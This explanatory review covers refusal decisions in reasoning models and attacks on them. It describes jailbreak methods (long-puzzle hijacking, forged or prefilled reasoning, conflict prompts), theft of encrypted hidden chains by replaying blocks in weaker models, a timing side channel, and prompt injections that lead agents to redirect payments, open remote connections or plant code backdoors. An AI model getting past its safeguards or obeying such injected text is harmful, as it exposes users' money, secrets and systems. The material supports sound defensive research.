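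Chains of thought can nevertheless look as if the model is changing its mind. Three language models labelled each sentence in a sample of chains as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched sides at least once. To test whether a switch affected the outcome, the researchers sampled 100 answers from the point just before it and 100 from just after. The refusal rate didn't change significantly at 71% to 92% of the switches, and about three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When the rate did change significantly, it nearly always moved in the direction the text suggested, so some genuine deliberation does occur.

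Words such as "wait" are a poor sign that a model is reconsidering in other tasks too. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that, on mathematics and science problems, models start sentences with such words about as often after settling on an answer as before.

### Do safety defences improve the decision?

Many defences assume a model will make better decisions if it thinks about safety. Ri and colleagues tested nine of them on the same four models. Three add safety reminders or checks while the model is thinking, and six retrain it. In the table, SafePath starts the chain of thought with a short phrase about safety, STAR-1 trains the model on the safety dataset from which Yong and Bach took their 50 examples, and RAPO uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the over-refusal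 rate.

| Model | No defence | SafePath | STAR-1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 6.0% | 68.2%, 13.5% | 41.0%, 45.5% | 34.7%, 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 21.2% | 30.7%, 49.1% | 39.2%, 49.8% | 17.7%, 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 38.5% | 31.9%, 71.9% | 35.8%, 45.3% | 55.4%, 53.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5%, 44.9% | 22.5%, 48.8% | 71.7%, 14.8% | 44.0%, 67.5% |

None of the nine defences lowered both rates on any model. The three that act during thinking also usually reduced deliberation, in that the chains of thought switched less often between complying and refusing.

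Requiring a method to reduce both attack success and over-refusal is a demanding test, though. On Qwen3-8B, RAPO cut attack success by 52 points and raised over-refusal by 29, so the average of the two error rates fell from 46% to 35%. The average fell by a similar amount on Olmo but rose on the other two models. RAPO therefore seems to have done more than make Qwen and Olmo refuse everything more often, although a developer might still reject a model that refuses half of these harmless prompts.

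The choice of prompts also affects the results. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which introduced another of the nine defences, reports that the defence cut Qwen3-8B's average error rate from 19.57% to 4.50% across three sets of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. When Ri and colleagues tested the same defence on that model, it lowered attack success to 30.9% but raised over-refusal to 44.6%. They had chosen harder prompts because current models do so well on the standard sets that differences between defences are hard to see.

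### The caution direction

Other researchers have changed whether a model refuses by intervening in its chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek distilled from R1. They averaged the model's activations over the first 150 tokens of the chain and compared the cases where it later refused with those where it complied. They called the difference the "caution" direction because it was strongest where the model wrote about legal or ethical concerns.

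Removing this direction raised the average harmfulness of the model's answers from 0.00 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed it only while the model was writing its chain of thought, the score rose to 0.69. Removing a direction computed from the end of the prompt had almost no effect, so they concluded that this model decides whether to refuse mostly within its chain of thought.

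Their 2026 revision, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, weakens that conclusion. They studied four models and chose the best layer separately for each direction. The table gives the average harmfulness score after removing each direction, on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse.

| Model | Direction from the chain | Direction from the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 0.29 |
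| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The direction from the chain worked clearly better only in the original model. In the other three, the direction from the end of the prompt worked at least as well, though scores varied too much between answers to tell reliably which was better. Removing the chain's direction also usually made the models worse at ordinary reasoning tasks, so it affects more than refusal.

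The revision has better evidence that the chain affects the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several chains for each prompt and several answers for each chain. For the distilled Llama model, the standard deviation of the harmfulness score averaged 0.21 across all answers to a prompt, but only 0.11 across answers that followed the same chain. On some prompts, the model refused in every answer that followed one chain and fully complied in every answer that followed another.

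The first sentence of the chain could determine the outcome. When asked to create a hoax website, the distilled Llama model always refused if its chain began by describing the user's request. If the chain began with the model taking on the task as its own, the average harmfulness score was at least 0.60. The same opening sentences had a similar effect on the distilled Qwen model. In gpt-oss-20b, refusal developed more gradually over the chain.

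### Separating the chain from the internal state

Changing the activations during the chain of thought also changes the text the model writes, so it is hard to tell which change affects the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two in the same distilled Llama model. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused and steered its activations away from refusal, varying how they treated the chain.

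| Activations | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Steered | Original, held fixed | 39–43% |
| Steered | None | 70% |
| Steered | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

With the activations unchanged, replacing the original chain with the rewritten one raised compliance from 0% to 48%. The chain's text therefore affects the outcome and isn't only a record of a decision made elsewhere. The original chain also helped the model refuse, since steering worked better without it. Combining steering with the rewritten chain produced 94% compliance, far above the rewritten chain alone or steering with the original chain. The experiment covers only one model, and the steering forced it to write chains it wouldn't normally write.

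### The refusal cliff

A third possibility is that a model is inclined to refuse for most of its chain and then complies anyway. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the final tokens of refusals and ordinary answers, then applied it along the chains of several reasoning models. In models with weak safety training, including DeepSeek's distilled ones, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off near the score of safer models, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens of the chain, which are mostly the fixed marker that ends the thinking. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

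The researchers traced the drop in the refusal score to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When they switched off the heads that lowered the score most, the attack success rate fell below 10%. Cutting the thinking short also reduced the drop and led to more refusals. These results are good evidence that something near the end of the reasoning chain suppresses refusals in the weaker models.

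The high score before the drop is harder to interpret because the probe may partly detect a harmful subject. It learned from refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The models could have detected harm throughout without ever being about to refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a similar gap in a medical model. Signs of concern about safety appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused, but signs of refusal mostly appeared only once it began to answer. The same signs of concern also appeared for requests that the model went on to answer.

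### Do these accounts conflict?

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. The harmfulness of gpt-oss-20b's answers to a given prompt hardly varied from one chain of thought to another, with an average standard deviation of 0.045, compared with over 0.2 in the distilled models. The prompt alone seems to determine most of gpt-oss's outcomes, while the particular chain matters more in distilled models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may have learned to imitate the form of deliberation without all of its function. However, gpt-oss is also larger, and it refuses so often that its answers have less room to vary.

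Model differences can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled Llama model has the caution direction and its activations also separate refusals from compliance at the first token. These findings are compatible if the model's initial state makes one outcome more likely but the chain can still change that outcome. A chain whose first sentence settles whether the model refuses would also produce low continuation variance at the 20% point.

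A probe can't distinguish between these explanations, because activations can predict an outcome without causing it. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would refuse or comply with an AUROC of 0.85, but steering along the average difference between refusal and compliance activations restored at most 7% of refusals. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found early signals that do influence models' decisions about whether to use a tool. Changing those signals reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, and the chain of thought often contained a justification for the new choice. Whether injected instructions also take effect this early is a separate question.

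The best causal evidence on how the start of the reasoning chain affects refusal comes from *First Token Matters* (2026). Yang, Yu and colleagues made DeepSeek's distilled models begin their chains with a single word related to safety. The attack success rate fell from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B. This large effect is one reason to train models to judge a request before they start thinking. It also means that the prompt alone hadn't determined many of the outcomes.

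When a model decides also depends on the prompt. A model can't make an informed decision at the first token if it hasn't yet found the harm, as with the requests that Fu and colleagues scattered through long texts. An early decision is more plausible when the harm is apparent as soon as the model has read the prompt, and longer thinking then adds less.

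## How can an attacker exploit the chain of thought?

In some models, the text of the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses, so an attacker who can influence that text may be able to prevent a refusal. Most attackers can't write in the chain directly, but they can give the model enough harmless work to fill it, or write a prompt that imitates or redirects the model's reasoning. They can also try to read a chain that the provider has hidden, which may contain information that the answer leaves out.

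### Filling the chain with harmless work

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) combines harmful requests with long puzzles such as Sudokus and logic grids. The target model often reasons about the puzzle for more than five minutes, and the puzzle's final instruction is to produce the harmful content. Another model writes the puzzle and revises it after each attempt, based on whether the target refused and how long its chain of thought was. The attack is therefore adaptive, and it needs only black-box access.

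The idea came from a pilot experiment on s1-32B that used 100 harmful requests and no puzzles. The model complied with 27% of the requests when the researchers cut its chain to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned for its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. These differences are too large to be due to chance, but s1-32B may be a poor guide to models with safety training. Its close relative s1.1-7B generates justifications for complying as it reasons, and a longer chain leaves room for more of them. Reasoning length had little effect on refusals by Qwen3-8B, which did have safety training.

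The full attack was much stronger. On 100 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, it succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. The best result for any earlier attack on these four models was 69%. The full attack also succeeded every time against four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the targets, was also used to judge whether the attacks succeeded.

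Changing the reasoning effort made little difference. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. The test used 50 requests, so the highest and lowest rates differ by only four requests. This is evidence against more effort protecting the model, but it doesn't show that more effort helps the attack. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the effort setting and the actual length of the chain of thought are related but distinct.

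### Refusal dilution

Zhao and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. Harmful words in the prompt strengthen the model's internal refusal signal, and harmless words weaken it. After thousands of tokens about a puzzle, the harmful request is a small part of what the model attends to, so the signal may become too weak to cause a refusal.

To test this, they found a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B. Removing it raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. They then measured the strength of the refusal signal as

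R = h · v

where h is the model's activation at the last token and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. They kept the puzzle and the request the same and varied the length of the puzzle reasoning from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens by cutting out its middle. As the chain got longer, R fell for harmful requests, mostly in the later layers, but stayed fairly stable for harmless ones. A smaller test on gpt-oss-20b showed a similar but weaker pattern.

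The researchers also measured attention. Each attention head divides a fixed total among all the earlier tokens, so a longer chain leaves less for the prompt. By itself, this crowding would reduce attention to the harmful request and to the puzzle in the same proportion. The researchers therefore used a ratio that crowding alone wouldn't change:

ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle in the prompt

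The ratio fell by about a sixth, from 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 with 4,000. The model's attention had shifted from the request towards the puzzle, as well as from the prompt towards the chain of thought.

Finally, they identified the 60 attention heads whose attention to the request fell most consistently as the chain grew. Switching off six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random ones, and heads in earlier layers had a larger effect than heads in later ones. This shows that the heads help maintain the signal, but not that their loss of attention makes the attack succeed. A more direct test would be to restore their attention to the request during an attack and check whether the model refuses again.

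*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly similar pattern. In successful jailbreaks, models paid less attention to harmful words in the prompt but more to those in the chain of thought. The first finding fits refusal dilution. The second suggests that the model hasn't simply lost track of the harmful subject, although a model writing a harmful answer would naturally attend to harmful material in its chain.

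### Length, difficulty or disguise?

The evidence for dilution is about internal signals, and it doesn't show how much of the attack's success comes from a long chain. The puzzles are also difficult, and they disguise the request. In one example against GPT-5, the original goal was to stop a child labourer from talking to the police. The prompt asked for a scene in which a supervisor controls what an apprentice tells an inspector, without mentioning child labour or the police, and GPT-5 described a strict but fairly ordinary workplace secrecy policy. This resembles the o1 experiments in which an automated attacker removed the bad intent from a request. A model could fail such a test because it didn't recognise the disguised request, however long it had been thinking.

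Another attack provides some evidence that disguising the request matters more than length. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes AE-CoT, which rewrites a harmful request as if it came from a teacher, then adds text that reads like reasoning. Limiting the length of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses reduced the attack's success rate only from 100% to 90%, although the answers became less harmful. Leaving out the rewriting step reduced the success rate against o1-mini from 90% to 50%.

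AE-CoT also worked on models without reasoning training. A prompt developed against the reasoning model Grok 3 succeeded on 90% to 100% of requests, with up to ten tries each, against five non-reasoning models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models produce no separate chain of thought, so the attack can't depend entirely on exploiting one. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking may still depend more on length, since it tries to exhaust the model with a long puzzle and AE-CoT doesn't.

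Researchers could separate the three explanations by pairing both plain and disguised requests with short puzzles, long puzzles, and long but easy tasks such as copying text. If a plain request succeeded after a long, easy task, length would be the likely cause. Zhao and colleagues put plain harmful requests after a puzzle when they measured the refusal signal, but their attack success rates don't isolate any of the three factors.

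### Imitating the model's reasoning

Three attacks from the first half of 2025 preceded this work. H-CoT puts the request in an innocent setting, such as a lesson, and adds altered excerpts of the model's own reasoning, so that the model continues from them instead of checking the request from scratch. Mousetrap passes the prompt through a series of transformations the model has to work through. AutoRAN uses a weaker model to attack a stronger one, and revises its prompts using clues from the reasoning in the stronger model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues ran all three on the same requests as their own attack.

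| Model | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

Claude 4 Sonnet looked much more robust than the other models until the new attack, which shows that resistance to known attacks can be a poor predictor of resistance to new ones.

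AE-CoT automates the search for text like H-CoT's. It describes adversarial reasoning by nine features, such as setting and style of thinking, with up to 50 options for each, taken from H-CoT attacks on o1. The search starts with ten random combinations, scores the target's answers to them, then mixes and alters the combinations for up to three generations. In a trial on five requests, it needed about 19 queries and 35 cents per request.

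Li and colleagues tested AE-CoT on 50 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success if GPT-4o rated its harm at least 3 out of 5.

| Model | H-CoT | AE-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 54% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 96% |

The search helped most against o1-mini and GPT-5. Against the other four models, its advantage over H-CoT was only one to three requests.

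H-CoT and AE-CoT put their imitation reasoning in the user's prompt. If an attacker can write the start of the chain itself, the target model may treat that text as its own earlier thinking. *BrainwashedLLM* (Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav, 2026) trained a small model with GRPO to write such openings. The reward favoured chains without refusals or safety advice. At first the small model exploited this by writing almost nothing, so the researchers added a penalty for very short chains.

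They then placed the small model's chains of thought at the start of four larger models' reasoning. Within five tries, the attack succeeded on 74% to 98% of requests against Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek's distilled 32B Qwen model, Magistral Small and Gemma 4 31B. If every request were equally hard and the tries were independent, each try would have had about a 24% to 54% chance of success. The attacker never queried the larger models while developing the attack, so their owners would have had no chance to detect it in advance.

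This fits the steering experiment of Yang, Meier and colleagues, in which a rewritten chain alone made a distilled Llama model more compliant. The method also closely resembles attacks that supply the opening words of an answer. The attacker must be able to insert text into the chain, as anyone running an open-weight model can. Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues say the method doesn't apply to models such as OpenAI's o-series, which hide the chain and don't let users write in it. An attacker might still place forged thoughts in material that an agent reads, as Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) do in *I Think, Therefore I Attack*.

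### Giving the model conflicting goals

An attacker can also redirect the chain of thought by adding a conflict to a harmful request. *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds. One set the model's values against each other, such as helpfulness against harmlessness. The other was a dilemma, such as a claim that someone would be in danger if the model refused. The prompts also told the model to put its detailed answer in its reasoning, so an attack could succeed through the chain even if the final answer was a refusal.

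The researchers used Llama Guard 3 to judge the results. On one set of harmful requests, QwQ-32B's attack success rate rose from 4.0% for plain requests to 49.2% with conflicts between values and 41.7% with dilemmas. Llama-Nemotron 8B's rate rose from 37.5% to 44.2% and 50.5%, respectively. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on only 50 requests from another set, where its rate rose from zero to 12% and 18%.

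The study includes the kind of control that the puzzle attack lacks. The control removed the conflict but kept the format, including the instruction to answer in the reasoning, and QwQ's rate was only 4.2%. The conflict therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect. Every individual conflict tested also raised QwQ's rate, so the effect is unlikely to have come from one lucky wording.

Models with extra safety training resisted the attacks much better. Two distilled R1 models trained on STAR-1 data, and a third with different safety training, had average attack success rates of about 3% or less. The policy-based reasoning in STAR-1 may help a model settle such conflicts. However, Liu and colleagues didn't adapt their prompts to these models, and they note that the stronger safety training may weaken other abilities.

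### A harmful chain with a normal answer

Some attackers may want harmful text in the chain of thought and nothing unusual in the answer. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that starts with harmless questions about medicine, law and general knowledge. A helper model finds harmful themes that are compatible with the correct answer, and the attack then presents the task as an authorised audit. The harmful text could matter in teaching or medical advice, where users read the reasoning as well as the conclusion. A filter that checks only answers would miss it.

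The attack succeeded 86.6% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, 86.4% on Qwen2.5-Max and 77.8% on o4-mini, averaging 83.6%. The threshold for success was low. Any harm score above 1 out of 5 counted if the answer kept its meaning, and the researchers took the best of three attempts. Average harm scores ranged from 2.3 to 3.6, so much of the text was only moderately harmful. OpenAI hides o4-mini's full chain of thought, so its result presumably concerns the reasoning steps shown to users.

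Persuasion mattered here too. Without the appeal to authority, the success rate on o4-mini fell from 79% to 54% across three of the question sets. Wang and Wang suggest this is because OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions from more authoritative sources, which an attacker can impersonate.

### Stealing hidden chains

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' full chains of thought, partly to stop competitors from training on them and partly to avoid revealing sensitive or harmful content. But a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. To avoid storing that reasoning, the companies sent it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returned with the next request. The customer couldn't read or alter the block.

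The cryptographer Matthew Green found a weakness in this design in May 2026. Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes replaying blocks from one session in another, even under a different account. In one case, a model had reasoned about a social security number, and the number reappeared in the new session. This suggested that each company used a single key for all its customers. However, Green couldn't reliably get models to reveal the blocks' contents. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results.

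Three months later, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) turned the weakness into a working attack in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Many blocks worked for other users and in other models from the same company. An attacker could take a block from a well-protected model, give it to a cheaper model with weaker safeguards, and get the cheaper model to copy out the reasoning. For example, an attacker could use Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to read the chains of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5's blocks didn't work in any other model, so it was evidently possible to restrict blocks to the model that produced them.

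The researchers couldn't compare the copies with the originals, so they compared the copies' lengths with the number of thinking tokens the companies reported. In an account for the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues give a median ratio of 1.00 for all three companies, with 82% to 89% of the copies within 5% of the reported length. The copies were also about five times as long as the summaries users normally see. Matching lengths don't prove that every word is right, but the copies included working details, such as passwords, that a model would be unlikely to invent.

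The researchers collected 6,708 agent sessions that users had posted online and decoded 315,320 blocks from them to see what chains could reveal about other people. They found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. Only 0.3% of the blocks leaked anything, but 4.9% of the sessions did, because a session contains many blocks. Much of the personal data belonged to invented people in benchmark tasks, but the sessions of real users contained 62 API keys, which give access to online services, and 33 passwords.

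Of the 704 sensitive items in real users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and users may have deleted others from the visible text before posting it. Asking an agent to clean up a session could make things worse, because the model sometimes listed the secrets in its chain while working out what to remove. Users couldn't check for this because they couldn't read the chain.

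Stolen chains can also help attackers jailbreak a model. The researchers asked Opus 4.8 to think about why certain cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The visible answer was harmless, but the chain described the cars' weaknesses. Developers can't easily solve this by training models to keep harmful content out of their chains, because this could make the chains less useful for monitoring what a model is doing.

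### Can a company keep a chain secret?

Panfilov and colleagues propose several fixes:

- Keep the chains on the company's servers and give the customer only a random identifier.
- Tie each encrypted block to one user, conversation and model.
- Cancel blocks that someone replays in a suspicious way.
- Train the weaker models to refuse to copy out hidden reasoning.

Storing the blocks on the server would keep them out of the attacker's reach, but it costs more. Tying blocks to a conversation would make it harder to switch models partway through or to shorten a long conversation. All the companies acknowledged the report, and the attacks had stopped working by August 2026. According to the Snyk account, the companies mainly tightened their checks so that a block works only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it.

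These fixes protect users whose old sessions are online, at least against this method, but they can't make a chain fully secret. A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so a successful jailbreak in the original conversation could still make it reveal the text. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted chains only "semi-hidden". When this protection fails, longer hidden chains could also leak more, as longer visible chains have been found to do.

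Hiding the chain also doesn't stop competitors from imitating a model's reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) trains models to reconstruct detailed chains from the questions, answers and summaries that a company reveals. Training on these reconstructions improved other models more than training on the answers and summaries alone. But the reconstructions are new text, so they wouldn't normally contain a user's password that appeared only in the hidden chain.

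An attacker may be able to learn a secret without recovering any of the chain's text. Green put a secret in a model's instructions and told the model to do a short calculation if a particular bit was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same either way, but the length of the encrypted reasoning block and the response time showed which calculation the model did. Green tested this on one byte, with ten trials for each of the eight bits. The leak comes from how much the model reasons, so better encryption wouldn't prevent it. Green suggests checking a request before the model starts to reason about it, but points out that the check often requires reasoning too.

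## Do reasoning agents resist prompt injection?

Agents give attackers another way to influence the chain of thought, because an agent reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote. With a prompt injection in this material, unlike a jailbreak, the user is honest, and the harm comes from what the agent does next, such as paying a stranger or sending out private files. Anthropic notes that browser agents are especially exposed because they can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

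Reasoning ought to help agents resist prompt injection, because the rule to follow the user and not the page is much clearer than most rules about harmful content. Extra thinking time helped o1 and several open models when the prompt stated a rule like this. But the rule is hard to apply because some instructions on a page are legitimate. A booking site may tell the agent to enter a code from the user's inbox, and an agent that ignored every instruction it read couldn't finish the job. The agent has to judge whether a step serves the user's request, and an attacker can make the wrong step look as if it does.

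### One hidden instruction, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill on a supplier's web page. An attacker has impersonated the user in hidden text on the page and requested a second payment to a different account.

1. The agent calls a tool to open the page. Nothing has gone wrong yet.
2. The tool returns the bill and the hidden note together. This is the first point at which the agent, or any monitor, could notice the injection.
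3. With thinking off, the agent goes straight to its next action, which might be the right payment or the attacker's.
4. With thinking on, the agent first writes a chain of thought, often over a thousand tokens long. It may notice the note and wonder who wrote it. If it concludes that the note came with the page, it pays only the bill and perhaps warns the user. If it concludes that the user left the note, it makes both payments.

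*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes real reasoning chains of this kind from simulated banking tasks. In one, the agent mistook the injected instruction for a note from the user, wavered between it and the original task, and then redirected a scheduled payment to the attacker's account. In another, the injected instruction was to change a password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had concluded only that the user's message was unclear and might be a test, and it had not mentioned the password or the injected text, but it went on to change the password.

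An agent can also notice an injection and still obey it. In banking tasks where the outcome varied from run to run, the agent discussed the injection early in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of the runs where it did not obey.

### When is the outcome settled?

Jia and colleagues tested how much of the outcome is already fixed when the agent reads the injection, using AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. They replayed each task up to the point where the agent first sees the injected text, then let the agent finish it eight times with thinking off and four times with thinking on.

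Let p be the agent's chance of obeying the injection from a given starting point, and m the average of p over all starting points. Their measure, the read-time share, is

V = (variance of p across starting points) / m(1 − m)

V is 1 if the agent always obeys from some starting points and never from the others, and 0 if its chance of obeying is the same from every starting point. Suppose it obeys 90% of the time from half the starting points and 10% from the rest. Then m is 0.5 and m(1 − m) is 0.25. Each p is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance is 0.16 and V is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. A monitor given only what the agent has read can explain at most this share of the variation in whether the agent obeys.

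For Qwen3-8B on all four kinds of task, V was 0.91 with thinking off and 0.62 with thinking on (95% interval for the change, −0.38 to −0.22). The share of starting points where repeated runs disagreed rose from 7% to 28%.

Qwen3's developers recommend different sampling settings for the two modes, so the drop might have come from more random sampling. A control on the banking tasks makes this unlikely. Giving the non-thinking agent the thinking mode's settings changed V by only −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.03), while turning thinking on with the settings held fixed changed it by −0.24 (−0.46 to −0.09).

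The length of the chain of thought doesn't explain the effect either. On the banking tasks, the agent reasoned for about as long under both types of injection, but V fell by 0.25 when the injection posed as a message from the user and by only 0.06 when it told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Jia and colleagues suggest that a fake user message leaves the agent with two requests that look legitimate, so it has more to weigh. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

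Moving part of the decision into the chain of thought doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Each cell in the table gives the value with thinking off, then on.

| Model | Tasks | Read-time share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four kinds | 0.91 → 0.62 | 42% → 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 0.81 → 0.64 | 94% → 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 8B | Banking | 0.53 → 0.30 | 6% → 51% |
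| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and Slack | 0.52 → 0.39 | 62% → 80% |

Thinking made both Qwen models more robust and the other two less robust. Nemotron's drop in robustness may partly reflect greater ability with thinking on, since a small model that can't carry out the attacker's task without thinking would look robust with it off. All four models continued tasks that Qwen3-8B had begun with thinking off, so the other three started from another model's work.

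### Where a defence could act

Jia and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains partway through and sampled four continuations from each cut to see how the decision develops. On the banking tasks, 66% of the variation in outcomes was already determined once the agent had read the injection, 78% after 30% of the chain, 84% after half and 87% after 70%. A defence could therefore act while the agent is still reasoning, for example by restating the user's task, but nobody has tested whether this helps in the same setting.

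A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought could also predict what the agent will do, but only if it is strong enough. After reading 30% of the chain, two cheaper monitors, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance at predicting which runs from the same starting point in a banking task would end with the agent obeying the injection. Stronger monitors, such as Claude Opus 4.8, came much closer to the best achievable score. The most accurate method was to sample several continuations and have GPT-5 judge the actions in them. This can require a safe copy of the environment so that simulated payments don't move real money.

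Strong models could also judge the agent's actual tool calls almost perfectly. This check gives no warning before the agent attempts a call, but such warning may be unnecessary if the system can block the call.

The extra variation also makes benchmark results less reliable, since most benchmarks run each task only once. On the travel tasks, thinking lowered the attack success rate by 4.6 points, but a comparison based on single runs would have shown an increase 14% of the time.

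### Injections that imitate the agent's thoughts

If a model treats its own reasoning as more trustworthy than a web page, an attacker can try to make the page look like reasoning. Illendula and colleagues tested this on two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. The user asked the agent to summarise a business document containing an injection. The attacker aimed either to open a remote connection and steal secrets from the agent's machine or to insert a backdoor into a code repository.

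The researchers wrote each injection in three styles. One was an ordinary list of instructions. The other two were chains of thought, one by MiniMax and one by GLM, written when the models were openly asked to do the same tasks. The researchers tried each style with and without the tags that mark a model's thinking, and ran every combination 50 times. Each table cell gives the success rate for the remote connection, then the backdoor.

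| Injected text | MiniMax, tags | MiniMax, no tags | GLM, tags | GLM, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42%, 50% | 8%, 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 0% |
| GLM's reasoning | 20%, 14% | 6%, 2% | 16%, 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Ordinary injected instructions failed in all 400 runs. When the injected text copied the model's own reasoning, the same goals succeeded up to half the time against MiniMax, although GLM mostly resisted. Removing the reasoning tags from the injected text cut the attack's success rate on MiniMax by about four-fifths, so filtering these tags out of documents would help but wouldn't be enough.

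The style may not be the only reason the injections worked. The copied reasoning also contained the model's own plan for the task, which Illendula and colleagues acknowledge could have contributed. The ordinary instructions that failed were tested in only one wording for each goal, which presented the task as a security exercise. In the AgentDojo tests, by contrast, injections posing as a message from the user often worked on Qwen3. The study also didn't test with thinking off, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes an agent more vulnerable overall.

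Imitating a model's reasoning also made attacks harder for users to notice. Both models' final responses nearly always mentioned injections written as ordinary instructions. But when the injection imitated MiniMax's reasoning style and used tags, about 70% of MiniMax's responses didn't mention it.

### Claude with thinking on and off

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. The table combines figures from the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026), Opus 4.8, and Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026), released in July. All figures are for the models without added safeguards. In the computer-use tests, the model operates a graphical screen. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, out of 10 attempts in the browser tests and 200 in the others. Each cell gives the rate with thinking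 off, then on.

| Model | Setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 20.0% → 17.8% | 85.7% → 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | 0.49% → 0.29% | 2.8% → 2.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 17.4% → 7.0% | 95.0% → 57.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 6.2% → 7.1% | 64.3% → 50.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 17.8% → 31.5% | 46.5% → 62.8% |
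| Opus 5 | Coding | 0.41% → 0.56% | 20.0% → 32.5% |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 0.39% → 0.54% | 7.1% → 7.1% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 4.3% → 3.7% | 11.6% → 8.5% |

Thinking lowered the per-attempt attack success rate in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in four. Most of the differences were small. The two largest were both for Opus 4.8, where thinking cut the success rate by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. The effect of thinking evidently depends on the setting and the attacks as well as the model.

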